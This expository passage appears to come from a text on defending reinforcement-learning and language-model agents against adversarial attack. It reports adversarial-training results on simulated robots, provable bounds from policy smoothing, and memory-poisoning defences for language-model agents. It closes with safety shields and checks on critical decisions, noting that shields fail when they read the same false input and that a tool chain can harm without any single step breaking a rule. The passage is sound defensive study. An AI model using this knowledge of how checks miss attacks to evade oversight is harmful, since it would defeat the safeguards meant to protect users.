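The obvious defence is to attack an agent during training so that it learns to cope. In the 2020 experiments, a simple version of this ruined the agents. Hopper's return without an attack fell from 3,168 to 174 when half the training steps were under attack, and it was still not robust. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a penalty on how much a disturbance could change the agent's action. In 2021 they also trained agents against an attacker that learned alongside them, and gave the agents a memory of past observations. The results for HalfCheetah show the price:

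| Training | Return without an attack | Return under the strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 |
| Penalty on changed actions | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker and memory | 5,766 | 2,485 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The penalty alone halves the ordinary return, so it raises the average return only if attackers disturb more than about 49% of runs. With all three measures, that threshold falls to 15%. A designer who cares most about the worst runs would accept robust training at much lower rates of attack. In the 2020 experiments, however, the penalty raised a simulated humanoid's return from 5,271 to 6,624 even without an attack.

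The last column isn't a guaranteed minimum. The strongest earlier attack reduced the return of an Ant agent with the penalty to 3,412, and an attacker trained on whole runs reduced it to 2,511. Zhang and colleagues thought in 2020 that a guaranteed return was out of reach for most tasks because the dynamics are too complicated. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) proved lower bounds on return by adding random noise to what the agent observes. Their guarantee holds only if the attacker's total disturbance over a run stays within a set limit, and the noise can make the agent perform worse when nobody is attacking.

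Defending language-model agents against manipulation can make their memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving information freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more openings. Some defences are simple to add. In six of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, adding one paragraph about where information came from reduced successful attacks from 110 out of 270 to 70, though it helped much more in some tasks than in others.

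### Checks at critical decisions

The performance difference lemma gives a simple lower bound on the return. Suppose an attacker can change at most k actions, each change reduces the return by at most u, and the agent otherwise acts as well as the reference policy. The attack then reduces the return by at most k × u. Designers can improve this bound by making attacks rarer or by reducing the loss from the worst single mistake.

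In the task with 100 decisions, an attacker who can change five actions can cause a loss of 60 + 4 × 0.1 = 60.4. If a reliable check protects the critical decision, five changes can cause a loss of at most 0.5. A check that misses 10% of attacks on that decision still lowers the expected loss to 6.4. Checking the 99 ordinary decisions instead would reduce the loss by only 0.4.

Schott and colleagues describe *safety shields*, which block an action that breaks a safety rule and substitute a safe one. Designers have to know the dangerous situations in advance and write rules for them. If a shield on a car reads the same false position as the driving policy, it will allow a turn into a wall, so it needs a separate sensor. When an agent chains tools, a harmful sequence may contain no action that breaks a rule by itself, so a check has to consider what the agent has already done, such as whether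 it read private files before asking to send an email.
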